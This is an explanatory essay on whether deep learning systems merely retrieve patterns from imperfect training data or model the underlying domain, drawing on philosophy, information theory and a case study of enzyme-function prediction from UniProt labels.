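# Do deep learning systems retrieve patterns from imperfect data or model the domain behind it?

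## What retrieving and modelling mean, and how to tell them apart

Deep learning is a family of methods by which a computer program learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. These programs translate text, predict the shapes of proteins and play board games. Their builders can measure how often the answers are right, but they can't tell from this how the program arrives at them. Similarly, one student may memorise the model answers to ten years of exam papers, while another learns to derive each answer from the principles of the subject. If the new paper repeats old questions, both give the same answers and earn the same mark, so the examiner can tell them apart only by changing the questions.

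A deep learning system's domain is the part of the world it is meant to be about, such as enzyme chemistry or planetary motion. The record is the data about that domain that the system is trained on, such as measurements, database entries, game transcripts or text. A system retrieves when it answers, exactly or approximately, by similarity to stored items of the record or by their frequency. It models the domain when it produces its answers using an internal structure that tracks the domain's states and rules, which researchers call a world model. The distinction matters because every record has gaps and errors, and people often argue that a system trained on a faulty record can only reproduce the record's patterns, including its faults.

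### Training, testing and data leakage

Deep learning uses neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers (the input) into another (the output) through a long chain of simple arithmetical steps, arranged in layers. The output also depends on adjustable numbers within those steps, called weights. A large language model, which is a neural network that produces text, has billions of them. Training software sets the weights. It feeds the network an example, compares the output with the answer attached to that example (its label), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of examples, the training set, often many times. Labels may come from people or from other software, and either can get them wrong or leave them out.

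Language models need no separate labels, since the text supplies them. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this with a well-known sentence about happy and unhappy families. The network receives every word but the last and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then adjusts the weights so that the correct word, "way", becomes more probable. This procedure directly rewards only good predictions, and the dispute is about whether a picture of the world arises as a means to making them. Saying that a model merely predicts the next word, or merely multiplies matrices, does not settle the dispute, because it leaves out the mechanism that turns a particular input into a particular output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the "Re-description Fallacy".

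A perfect score on the training set proves little, since a program that stored every example would get one too. Developers therefore keep part of the data, called the held-out test set, out of training and use it only for the final test. Performance on such new data is called generalisation. *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues) describes overfitting as a failure of generalisation, where a model does much worse on new data than on its training examples. The paper also points out that no model can go beyond its examples without assumptions. Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and a learning system's tendency to prefer some of these rules over others is its inductive bias.

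A held-out test works only while the test answers stay out of the training set. If exact or near copies get in, which is called data leakage or contamination, the test measures memory. Leakage is hard to prevent for language models because their training text comes from the internet, where people post and discuss test questions. It is also hard to detect because a search for identical text misses paraphrases. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the training data of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, contained solutions to problems from the programming contest Codeforces. On problems absent from that data, the model did much worse than its reported results.

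### From a lookup table to a mechanism

Several designs lie between pure retrieval and a full model, and arithmetic on a twelve-hour clock illustrates the main ones. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. There are 144 such sums, and a program can answer all of them from a lookup table that stores each sum with its result. If someone deletes the entry for nine plus five, the program cannot answer that sum.

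Nearest-neighbour matching fills in the missing entry with the answer from the most similar remaining entry. For nine plus five that might be nine plus four, so the program returns one o'clock, which is close but wrong. The method works well where similar cases mostly share an answer. Lawrence and colleagues describe an older family of methods that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape in this way. The software looks for an evolutionary relative whose shape has already been determined by experiment and uses that shape as a template. It uses the physics of folding only in a final adjustment step.

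A heuristic is a local rule that gives right answers in some situations without representing the general rule. On the clock, ordinary addition is a heuristic because it gives the right hour for the 66 sums that do not run past twelve but fails on the other 78. Real networks pick up heuristics that their builders never intended. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network for telling malignant from benign skin lesions that came to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. Another network played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels. A large enough collection of heuristics may nevertheless cover almost every case in a given test.

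A compact mechanism that tracks the domain is at the far end. For the clock, the mechanism is a rule: start at the first number and move the hand round the dial by the second. This rule takes up less space than the table and covers every sum, including any missing from the record.

Jacob Andreas of MIT, whose scheme Mitchell reports, draws a similar distinction, sorting models by the questions they can answer. His example is the solar system. A lookup table answers only the questions already in it. A map also shows which planet lies closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where Mercury will be relative to Earth tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. When she wrote, Mitchell judged that language models had something like maps and perhaps orreries, but that there was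 little evidence of detailed causal simulation.

The same network can retrieve early in training and model later, so "retrieval or understanding" is a poor way to put the question. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, or clock arithmetic. As Goldstein and Levinstein relate, the network first reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training sums but did badly on held-out ones, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, accuracy on the held-out sums rose too, a late jump known as grokking. Inside the network, the researchers found a procedure that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and the memorised component had disappeared. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) notes that a drop in the network's internal complexity typically accompanies grokking, as it should if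 a short rule has replaced a long list.

A single network can also both retrieve and model. Beckmann and Queloz cite research in which language models reproduce stretches of training text word for word, exploit simple word statistics, apply shallow heuristics and, for some tasks, use more sophisticated mechanisms. They advise asking which kind of mechanism a given model uses for a given task. Some tasks require retrieval. For example, nobody can derive the date of a battle from principles, so any system that gives it correctly has stored it.

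### Block's conversing machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine at the extreme end of this range. Programmers list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that open with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the judge replies, it narrows the search to conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from typed conversation which partner is a machine and which is a person. Yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because some programmer thought of every clever reply beforehand.

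Block also gives a human example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves on to the other board. An observer could not tell this from the moves alone. Block concludes that behaviour alone does not settle whether a performance is intelligent, since that depends partly on how the system produces it. He allows that beings with very different inner workings from ours could be intelligent, and that a machine equipped with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disagrees with Block's argument and attributes his example machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

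No real system could be Block's machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> different strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour of conversation is far longer than twenty words. Only a small share of the strings would make sense, but no device could store even that share. For real systems, the alternative explanation to modelling is approximate retrieval combined with heuristics. Unlike Block's complete table, this combination fails on some inputs, so behavioural tests are still useful if they include those inputs.

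### Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* traces to Aristotle the view that we go from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred by learning its cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes understanding in terms of connections, as when a person makes sense of spilt coffee by linking it to a jolt from someone's knee. More recent work includes kinds of dependence other than causation. On the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's account, which Lawrence and colleagues apply to biology, someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of its dependence relations. Lawrence and colleagues also discuss Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that better understanding means generating more information from less stored information. Both accounts make understanding a matter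 of degree, and the clock rule ranks high on both while the table ranks low.

Much of the disagreement over language models is about whether statistical learning can produce a model of the domain. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense; 51 per cent said yes and 49 per cent said no. One of the paper's examples shows why high test scores had not settled the question. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" tended to mark the correct statement. When they altered the test to remove such cues, BERT did roughly no better than random guessing.

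Mitchell and Krakauer contrast this with how human understanding has progressed towards compressed, causal models, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. They leave open whether correlation on a vast scale might be a different kind of understanding. They also don't define "understanding", as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out before offering a framework built on questions, answers and explanations. The even split among researchers may therefore be partly a disagreement about what the word means.

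Beckmann and Queloz try to make "understanding" testable by tying grades of it to mechanisms that researchers can look for inside a network. At the lowest grade, conceptual understanding, an internal feature unites the different appearances of one thing. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers forced this feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding adds factual links between features, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can include tracking a situation as it changes. In principled understanding, a compact rule replaces many separate facts, as it did in the clock network. A model may reach one grade on a topic and get no further. Beckmann and Queloz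 also stress that the higher mechanisms run alongside cruder ones, which they count as a difference from human thought.

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the larger question of whether ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires would require. They argue that the models do represent the world, based on five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including that internal states carry information and influence the output. They consider it undecided whether the models have the dispositions. Their treatment of memorisation is useful beyond that debate. If representing something only requires carrying information about it, then memorised answers also represent their domain. Memorisation is an objection only under a stricter standard that requires a robust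 model or reasoning that makes sense of the world. Much of their evidence against the memorisation objection comes from small networks trained on a single narrow task, so it shows what such training can produce but not how a commercial chatbot handles any particular question.

The distinction between retrieving and modelling does not concern consciousness. In Mitchell and Krakauer's survey of the debate, critics of language models say that understanding "tickle" means connecting the word with a sensation, which a model trained on text has never had. That may be right about feeling a tickle, but a system could track what causes tickling and what follows from it without feeling anything. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise treat consciousness as a possible further condition for being something that can be harmed. The issue scarcely arises for models of enzymes or planets. Whether people come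 to understand a phenomenon by using a network is a separate question. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity.

### Six kinds of evidence

Tests of how far a system models its domain can mislead in both directions. A system that retrieves patterns may pass because the test was easy for it, and a system with a sound model may make mistakes for unrelated reasons, as a capable student does under time pressure. Millière and Buckner make this point using the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. Researchers therefore combine several kinds of evidence.

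One way to tell retrieving from modelling is to sort test items by how closely each resembles its nearest training example, then measure accuracy at each level of similarity. A system that only retrieves should do well on close matches and get steadily worse as similarity falls, until it is guessing. In the fourteenth round of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes, the network AlphaFold2 had an especially large lead on proteins without a reliable template, according to Lawrence and colleagues. Template matching helps least with those proteins, although AlphaFold2 does draw on the sequences of related proteins.

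*Comparison with baselines.* A baseline is a deliberately simple method that a system must beat before its success counts as evidence of anything more complex. It might always give the most common answer, or copy the label of the nearest training example. A pure retriever should score about the same as a good retrieval baseline, so if such a baseline matches a system's high score, that score is not evidence that the system models the domain.

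One kind of test changes a question slightly so that a different answer is correct. A system that only retrieves should keep giving the answer to the stored question. Related tests change the details of a question but still require the same kind of inference. For example, GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, matched nine-year-olds on classic puzzles about what a person with a false belief will do, but Millière and Buckner report that small variations on the puzzles lowered its performance significantly.

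*Probes with interventions.* A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property of the domain from a network's internal activity. A successful probe is weak evidence by itself. In Millière and Buckner's comparison, a good enough instrument could work out from a pond's ripples which letters someone had thrown in, but the pond would still not represent the word they spell. Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, which means changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. A probe may well find something in a pure retriever, but editing what it found should not produce the answers that would be correct if the domain had changed in the same way.

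One test is how well a system learns a new task from a few examples. A student who can derive answers needs only one or two worked cases to cope with a new notation, whereas one who memorises them needs a new set of model answers. Similarly, a system with a usable model of its domain should pick up a related task quickly and extend it to cases the examples left out, while a pure retriever should stay close to the examples. However, the new task may already have appeared in a large training set, and this data leakage can look like quick learning.

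*Verified novelty.* The last kind of evidence is an answer that was not in the record and that someone has independently confirmed by experiment or proof. A pure retriever should produce such an answer only by luck or by joining stored pieces that happen to fit. Block's machine can produce a witty pun, but only one that a programmer has already written down. A claim of novelty requires checking both the answer and the earlier literature. The literature check is harder to complete, because a search that finds no precedent may have missed one.

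## The argument from imperfect records

People who doubt that deep learning systems model anything often start from the quality of the data. Their argument has three premises and three conclusions.

1. The record leaves out parts of the domain and gets other parts wrong.
2. The system learns about the domain only through the record.
3. Training rewards the system for matching the record, whether or not the record matches the domain.
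4. Therefore the system cannot contain anything about the domain that the record lacks.
5. It will also repeat the record's errors.
6. It retrieves patterns from the record and does not model the domain.

The premises fit a language model fairly well. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, counts at least two losses before training starts. The internet contains only part of what people know and think, and it overrepresents some languages, communities and topics. The training set, in turn, is only a version of the internet. Developers usually train the model further on people's preferences among its answers. That changes what training rewards, but preferences are another imperfect record, because people sometimes prefer a false answer.

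Each of the three conclusions can be false while another is true. A lookup table of all 144 clock sums, copied from a flawless source, is complete and repeats no errors, but it only retrieves. If 14 of the sums in the record are wrong, a table repeats all 14 errors, while a program that has learned the rule of the clock gives the correct sums. A solar system simulator that uses a faulty measurement of Jupiter's mass models its domain but still passes on the error.

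These questions also need different evidence. To test whether a system can contain information that its record lacks, researchers need a correct answer that the record neither states nor implies. To test whether it repeats the record's errors, they need a more reliable source to check both the system and the record against. To test whether it retrieves its answers, they need to examine how it produces them, using baselines, altered questions and interventions.

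### Chiang's blurry JPEG

The best-known statement of the argument is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), a New Yorker essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. It opens with an incident from 2013, when workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three measured 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored similar-looking patches of an image only once, and its software had treated the three labels as the same patch. This is lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding information that cannot be recovered from the compressed file alone. JPEG pictures and MP3 recordings also use it, while lossless compression, such as the zip format, allows exact reconstruction. Chiang notes that readers would have noticed a problem if the copy had been blurred, but the wrong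 numbers were sharp and legible.

He then imagines someone who is about to lose the internet forever and has a server with room for one per cent of its text. A program could store statistical regularities in place of the words and answer questions with the gist. Chiang thinks a language model is much like this. He considers its hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, to be compression errors like the room labels, and finds them unsurprising when 99 per cent of the original is gone. He compares how a model fills gaps to interpolation, in which image software estimates a missing pixel from the pixels around it.

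Chiang himself gives the main reason why compression does not imply retrieval. Suppose a text file contains a million worked sums. Any compression program could shrink it, but he says the best way to shrink it would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. The calculator would reproduce every sum in the file and any other sum. Similar reasoning underlies a prize that Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, has offered since 2006 for the best lossless compression of a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. A program that encoded the rule that force equals mass times acceleration could leave out many words from the physics pages.

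Chiang's case therefore depends on whether language models have found such principles, and his evidence is GPT-3's arithmetic. GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to ten per cent with five-digit numbers. Its wrong answers suggested that it did not carry the 1. Few web pages contain any particular sum, so Chiang accepts that the model had not simply memorised the answers. He concludes that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. This is evidence that one model from 2020 used a heuristic, but it does not show that lossy compression always produces only heuristics. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic learned a general procedure.

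Chiang also says he would drop the analogy if models produced text as good as the text they were trained on, since a JPEG gets worse each time it is saved again. One sign of this would be companies' willingness to train new models on the output of old ones. Developers now do so, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which such synthetic data improved models' abilities. This partly meets Chiang's condition. However, developers often filter or check synthetic text before using it, so the benefit may come from the selection as much as from the typical quality of the output.

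A week after the essay appeared, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied in *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He points out that ChatGPT, unlike a JPEG, doesn't have to recreate a particular original. An encyclopaedia entry could be written in many equally good ways, and the existing one is a random pick from them. Fortnow compares training to making orange-juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness as a factory removes water, and adding new randomness produces a different article of the same kind.

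He states this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. Let x be the real article, K(x) its Kolmogorov complexity, and p a short program that describes a set of m possible articles, including x. Picking one article from the set takes log m bits, and for a good description |p| + log m ≈ K(x). An ideal model would keep p, which holds what the articles have in common, and pick from the set at random.

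A reader fairly objected in a comment on the post that Chiang's analogy still holds if the "original picture" is the knowledge in the text rather than its exact words. Fortnow explains how a model can lose the wording and keep the content, but if all the articles in the record share a mistake, the articles that resemble them will probably share it too. Fortnow also acknowledges that no algorithm can find the ideal program, so real systems will sometimes make mistakes.

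### Kambhampati and Sutskever on prediction

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues directly that language models retrieve patterns. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls them "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, and he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model. Unlike a database, which returns its entries exactly, a language model rebuilds a probable continuation word by word, mixing and matching. Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval and attributes both the models' apparent creativity and their hallucinations to it.

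His evidence comes from planning puzzles such as Blocks World, in which the solver must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 per cent of the problems, more than its predecessors. To find out whether it was planning or recalling, Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the problems otherwise the same. GPT-4's performance collapsed, although standard planning software has no trouble with such changes. In separate studies from his laboratory, asking a model to check its own solutions worsened its performance, because it accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones.

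The renaming test is good evidence that GPT-4's success depended on familiar wording. It covers no model later than GPT-4, released in 2023, so it cannot settle what later models do. The n-gram description also explains less than it seems to. A literal table of 3,001-word sequences could not exist, just as Block's table of conversations could not, and most long sequences in a new question never occurred in training. The network must somehow treat new sequences like old ones, and the dispute is about how it does so. Kambhampati does not deny that models absorb a great deal about their domains. He recommends using them as a source of approximate knowledge about what actions require and cause, provided that people refine that knowledge and separate software does the planning or checks the plans.

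Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same training procedure. He holds that text is a projection of the world, roughly as a shadow is of an object, and that a network has to recover much of the world to predict the text well. Finzi and colleagues quote his 2019 example of a murder mystery in which the text eventually names the criminal. Sutskever says that a model that can predict the name must have inferred from the evidence who committed the crime.

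Finzi and colleagues point out that the novelist may not have made that inference, because she may have chosen the murderer first and written the story around the choice. Predicting a text can therefore require inferences that writing it did not. They tested this on a small scale with a program that generates a sequence of 512 symbols, choosing each from a set of eight with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. The network receives the table of these probabilities with some removed, followed by the sequence. Its final error matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses the visible probabilities and estimates the missing ones from the symbols so far. The program never estimates anything, so the network had learned a procedure that the program did not use.

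Even so, "must" is too strong in the murder mystery example. A reader who knows that the least likely suspect is often guilty will name some murderers without following the evidence. Training to predict text pushes a network towards reconstructing the crime only where the text contains enough evidence and no simpler heuristic predicts the murderer as well.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory gives an exact form to the claim that a system cannot contain what its record lacks. The mutual information between two things, written I(A;B), is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let D be the domain, R the record and M the trained model. If M depends on D only through R, then

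I(D;M) ≤ I(D;R).

This is the data-processing inequality. However cleverly someone processes the record, the result cannot carry more information about the domain than the record did.

Take a single yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely beforehand. The uncertainty about it is 1 bit. A laboratory records the answer but gets it wrong 10 per cent of the time. Someone who reads the entry is then 90 per cent sure of the answer, and the uncertainty that remains is

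H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits.

The entry therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the fact. A model that learns about the fact only from this entry cannot carry more information about it, and its expected accuracy is at most 90 per cent.

The limit is much less severe for a large record. A million unrelated facts, each recorded with the same error rate, would give about 531,000 bits in total, and the facts of a domain are seldom unrelated. Suppose they all follow from one of 1,024 equally likely rules. Identifying the rule takes 10 bits, which 19 such entries could in principle supply. A practical method would need more entries, but a record with thousands has more than enough. A system that found the rule could then answer correctly where the record is wrong. Independent errors can cancel out in this way, but shared errors may lead the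 system to a wrong rule. The inequality therefore does not support the general claim that a system will repeat its record's errors.

It doesn't support the claim about retrieval either. A complete table of clock sums contains the same information as the rule for adding hours on a clock, since either one gives all 144 answers.

The condition that M depends on D only through R can also fail. Designers often know something about the domain and build it into a network's architecture, for instance by ensuring that rotating a molecule does not change its predicted energy. This inductive bias adds information that the training examples may lack. Nottingham, a blogger who says she has no training in the field, makes a related point in defence of the inequality. Researchers had offered apparent counterexamples to it, such as decryption, which makes a text far more useful although it only processes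 what is already there. She replies that anyone who tries every possible key needs outside knowledge of the language to recognise the right result among the gibberish. The supposed counterexamples omit the information that enters through the choice of processing method.

A system may also learn about the domain from new experiments or from software that checks its answers, such as a proof checker. If E stands for these new results, the upper limit on I(D;M) becomes I(D;R,E), which can be far higher than the original limit.

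### Why discarding detail can help

In their ICLR paper *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) agree with Chiang that language models are lossy compressions of their training data, but they see the loss as the way the models learn. Conklin explains why in his essay by comparing two slightly different recordings of one song. The recordings may have almost no bits in common, so a format that preserves every bit keeps them far apart, while a format that drops what listeners cannot hear brings them close together. Similarly, a system that discards incidental detail treats more cases alike and can extend what it has learned to new cases.

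What counts as incidental depends on the goal. A giant clam, in one of Conklin's examples, divides everything it sees into movement and no movement, which is enough for it to shut when a predator swims by. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues published in 2000, makes the idea precise. Let X be the input, Y the thing to predict and Z the system's internal representation of X. In a language model, X is the preceding text, Y the text that follows and Z the network's internal activity. The best representation minimises

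I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z).

The first term measures how much the representation keeps about the input, and the second how much it keeps about the target. β sets the weight on prediction. When β is near zero, the best representation keeps nothing about the input, and as β grows, it keeps more of what helps predict Y. Each value of β has a best possible trade-off, and together these trade-offs form a boundary that no representation can cross. Conklin and colleagues score a model by dividing I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z), and the score approaches 1 as the model nears the boundary.

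Early in training, the representations of OLMo2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, gained information about the text to come. Once the model's prediction error began to level off, they lost information about the preceding text and moved slowly towards the boundary. The 32-billion-weight version followed the same course. The one-billion-weight version completed the early phase but then drifted slowly away from the boundary, which suggests that a network needs a certain size to compress such varied data well.

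The researchers also compared 47 open models on six standard tests. The compression score had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance, where 1 would be perfect, while the amount of information about the target alone did not correlate significantly. They computed the scores from general web text, not from the test questions. The compression score predicted performance in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not in following instructions.

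These measurements are approximate, since they rest on 10,000 samples of text and on sequences of at most four tokens (words or pieces of words), because longer sequences recur too rarely to count. Conklin and colleagues present them as useful for comparing models, not as true values. A correlation across models also cannot show that compression causes good performance. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier work on smaller networks that questioned the theory. Saxe and colleagues found that the compression phase can depend on the mathematical function the network's units use, and Goldfeld and colleagues found that generalisation does not necessarily require compression.

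The results still count against any argument that a model cannot generalise simply because it is lossy. They are weaker evidence about the domain, because the target Y is text. A model close to the boundary keeps whatever helps to predict the next words, which can include a popular mistake, and may drop facts that seldom affect what people write. Conklin illustrates the danger with an MP3 of a dog whistle, which would probably lose the only information in the signal because the format is designed for human hearing.

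Generalising does not require a world model either. Conklin describes a language model as interpolating within a space where things that play similar roles lie close together, and Chiang also uses "interpolation" for the process that produces the blur. They largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about how much it can achieve. Interpolation is approximate retrieval if the space groups cases by surface resemblance, but it could be part of a world model if the layout of the space follows the states and rules of the domain. A compression score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

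### Epiplexity and limited computation

The data-processing inequality does not account for how much computing an observer can do. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out every winning chess position from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. Its weights take up megabytes, but by standard measures it gained almost no information, because a short program could generate everything it learned. Finzi and colleagues think these measures miss what matters for learning. They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity".

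Take some data X and a limit T on running time, and consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Each program P has two costs in bits. One is its own length, |P|. The other is the expected length of the data when its predictions serve as a code, E[log₂ 1/P(X)], which is small if the program predicts well. Let Q be the program with the lowest total cost. Then

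S<sub>T</sub>(X) = |Q| and H<sub>T</sub>(X) = E[log₂ 1/Q(X)].

S<sub>T</sub> is the epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can find in the data. H<sub>T</sub> is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a very short one that treats heads and tails as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity.

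Finzi and colleagues demonstrate the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15, the output was regular and the model soon learned all there was to learn. Rule 30 gave output that looked random, and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the model kept improving as it received more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. The output of rule 54 contains gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and collide in predictable ways. All three programs are short and similar, and none adds information in the standard sense to its random starting row, but only rule 54 gave a learner with limited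 computation much structure to find.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared a network that had to give the final row in one step with a network that could work through the rows in between. With modest computation, the one-step network did better and its epiplexity rose, apparently because it was learning more about gliders and their collisions. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably found the short rule itself. High epiplexity can therefore reflect many approximate regularities rather than a compact, exact model, which would have lower epiplexity.

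The measure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a risk model can learn something about real crises from simulated ones, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code.

The data-processing inequality still holds for mutual information, but epiplexity narrows the conclusion that a system cannot contain what its record lacks. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position without stating it, and computation can work out such implicit answers so that a player can use them. It cannot supply an answer that the record leaves open, such as a date that no document states or hints at. Epiplexity also measures structure regardless of its content, including consistent errors in a record, which a network can learn as readily as facts. Finzi and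 colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee success on any particular task.

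## Enzyme functions predicted from database labels

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a gene fixes their order, so researchers can read protein sequences from a sequenced genome. The sequences do not show what the proteins do, and finding out takes laboratory work, sometimes years for a single protein. Several groups have therefore trained neural networks to predict an enzyme's function from its sequence. Here the domain is the chemistry of living cells, and the imperfect data is a database in which most labels are untested inferences.

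The labels are Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which classify enzymes by the reactions they speed up. An EC number has four parts, as in EC 1.1.1.1 for alcohol dehydrogenase. The first part gives the general type of reaction, the second gives the type of molecule or chemical group involved, the third adds detail about the reaction, and the fourth identifies the specific activity. Enzymes that share the first three parts do similar chemistry, usually on different molecules. A dash marks a part that nobody has established, so EC 2.7.1.- can stand for an enzyme that attaches phosphate to an unidentified sugar.

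### How a protein gets its label

UniProt is the most widely used database of protein functions. Its curators read published experiments and attach the results to the proteins. Software then copies these labels to proteins with similar sequences, because similar proteins usually share an ancestor and often a function. Curators have reviewed the entries in Swiss-Prot, the smaller part of UniProt. The much larger part, TrEMBL, holds entries labeled automatically.

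Few labels rest directly on experiments. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an audit of enzyme predictions, cites estimates from less than 0.5 per cent to 15 per cent for the share of UniProt proteins with experimentally based labels. *How Not to be Seen* (Ma, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of public protein sequences that curators have annotated by hand from the literature at under 0.1 per cent. Even well-kept collections depend heavily on copied labels. Ma and colleagues considered 36,732 enzymes from a curated database as possible test items and kept only the 9,901 whose labels had experimental support.

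Errors get in at each step. Curators miss papers, so one database can list a protein's function as unknown years after another database has recorded it. Databases may also use different names for the same protein. Software sometimes fails to copy a correct label to related proteins that share the function, and it may record only one function of a protein that has several.

The most troublesome error involves paralogues, which are related genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. One copy can keep the old function while the other takes on a new one. The two proteins may remain very similar, since changing a few amino acids can be enough to alter what an enzyme does. Software that relies on overall similarity then gives both the same label. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite research in which copying labels in this way mislabelled up to 80 per cent of the members of some protein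 families, and the problem grew over time.

### DeepECtransformer

The network they audited is DeepECtransformer, which Kim, Kim and colleagues presented in *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (*Nature Communications*, 2023). Kim and colleagues took enzymes with complete EC numbers from UniProt's April 2018 release, removed redundant and very long sequences, and dropped every EC number with fewer than 100 sequences. This left about 22.5 million enzymes and 2,802 labels. They then split the enzymes at random into training, validation and test sets in an 8:1:1 ratio.

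The network processes a protein much as a language model processes a sentence, with amino acids in place of words. Two transformer layers, the type used in language models, combine information from different positions along the chain. Two further layers detect short local patterns, and a final layer gives each of the 2,802 labels a score between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues used the validation set to tune a separate threshold for each label, and the program assigns every label whose score passes its threshold. If no label passes, the program looks for a similar enzyme in Swiss-Prot and copies its label. This fallback raises the number of possible labels to 5,360.

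Kim and colleagues compared DeepECtransformer with DIAMOND, a fast similarity search, on about two million test enzymes. They gave each program an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of assigned labels that are correct and recall (R) is the share of correct labels that the program finds. DeepECtransformer scored 0.961 and DIAMOND 0.734 when all predictions were pooled. The scores were 0.809 and 0.539 when rare EC numbers counted as much as common ones.

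In the pooled comparison, DIAMOND and the network differed more in coverage than in accuracy. DIAMOND's labels were slightly more precise (0.981 against 0.971), but it gave no label to about a third of the enzymes. According to the paper's methods, DIAMOND searched 226,325 enzymes from Swiss-Prot, about one-eightieth as many as the network had trained on. The comparison therefore does not show how well a search of the network's training set would have done, which is the most important baseline for detecting retrieval.

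Most of the test labels, like those in the training set, were copied automatically, so a high score means close agreement with UniProt, including any mistakes it repeats. A random split also tends to put close relatives of the test enzymes into the training set. Kim and colleagues report that the network outperformed the other tools on enzymes with low similarity to the training data, but the labels for those enzymes came from the same database.

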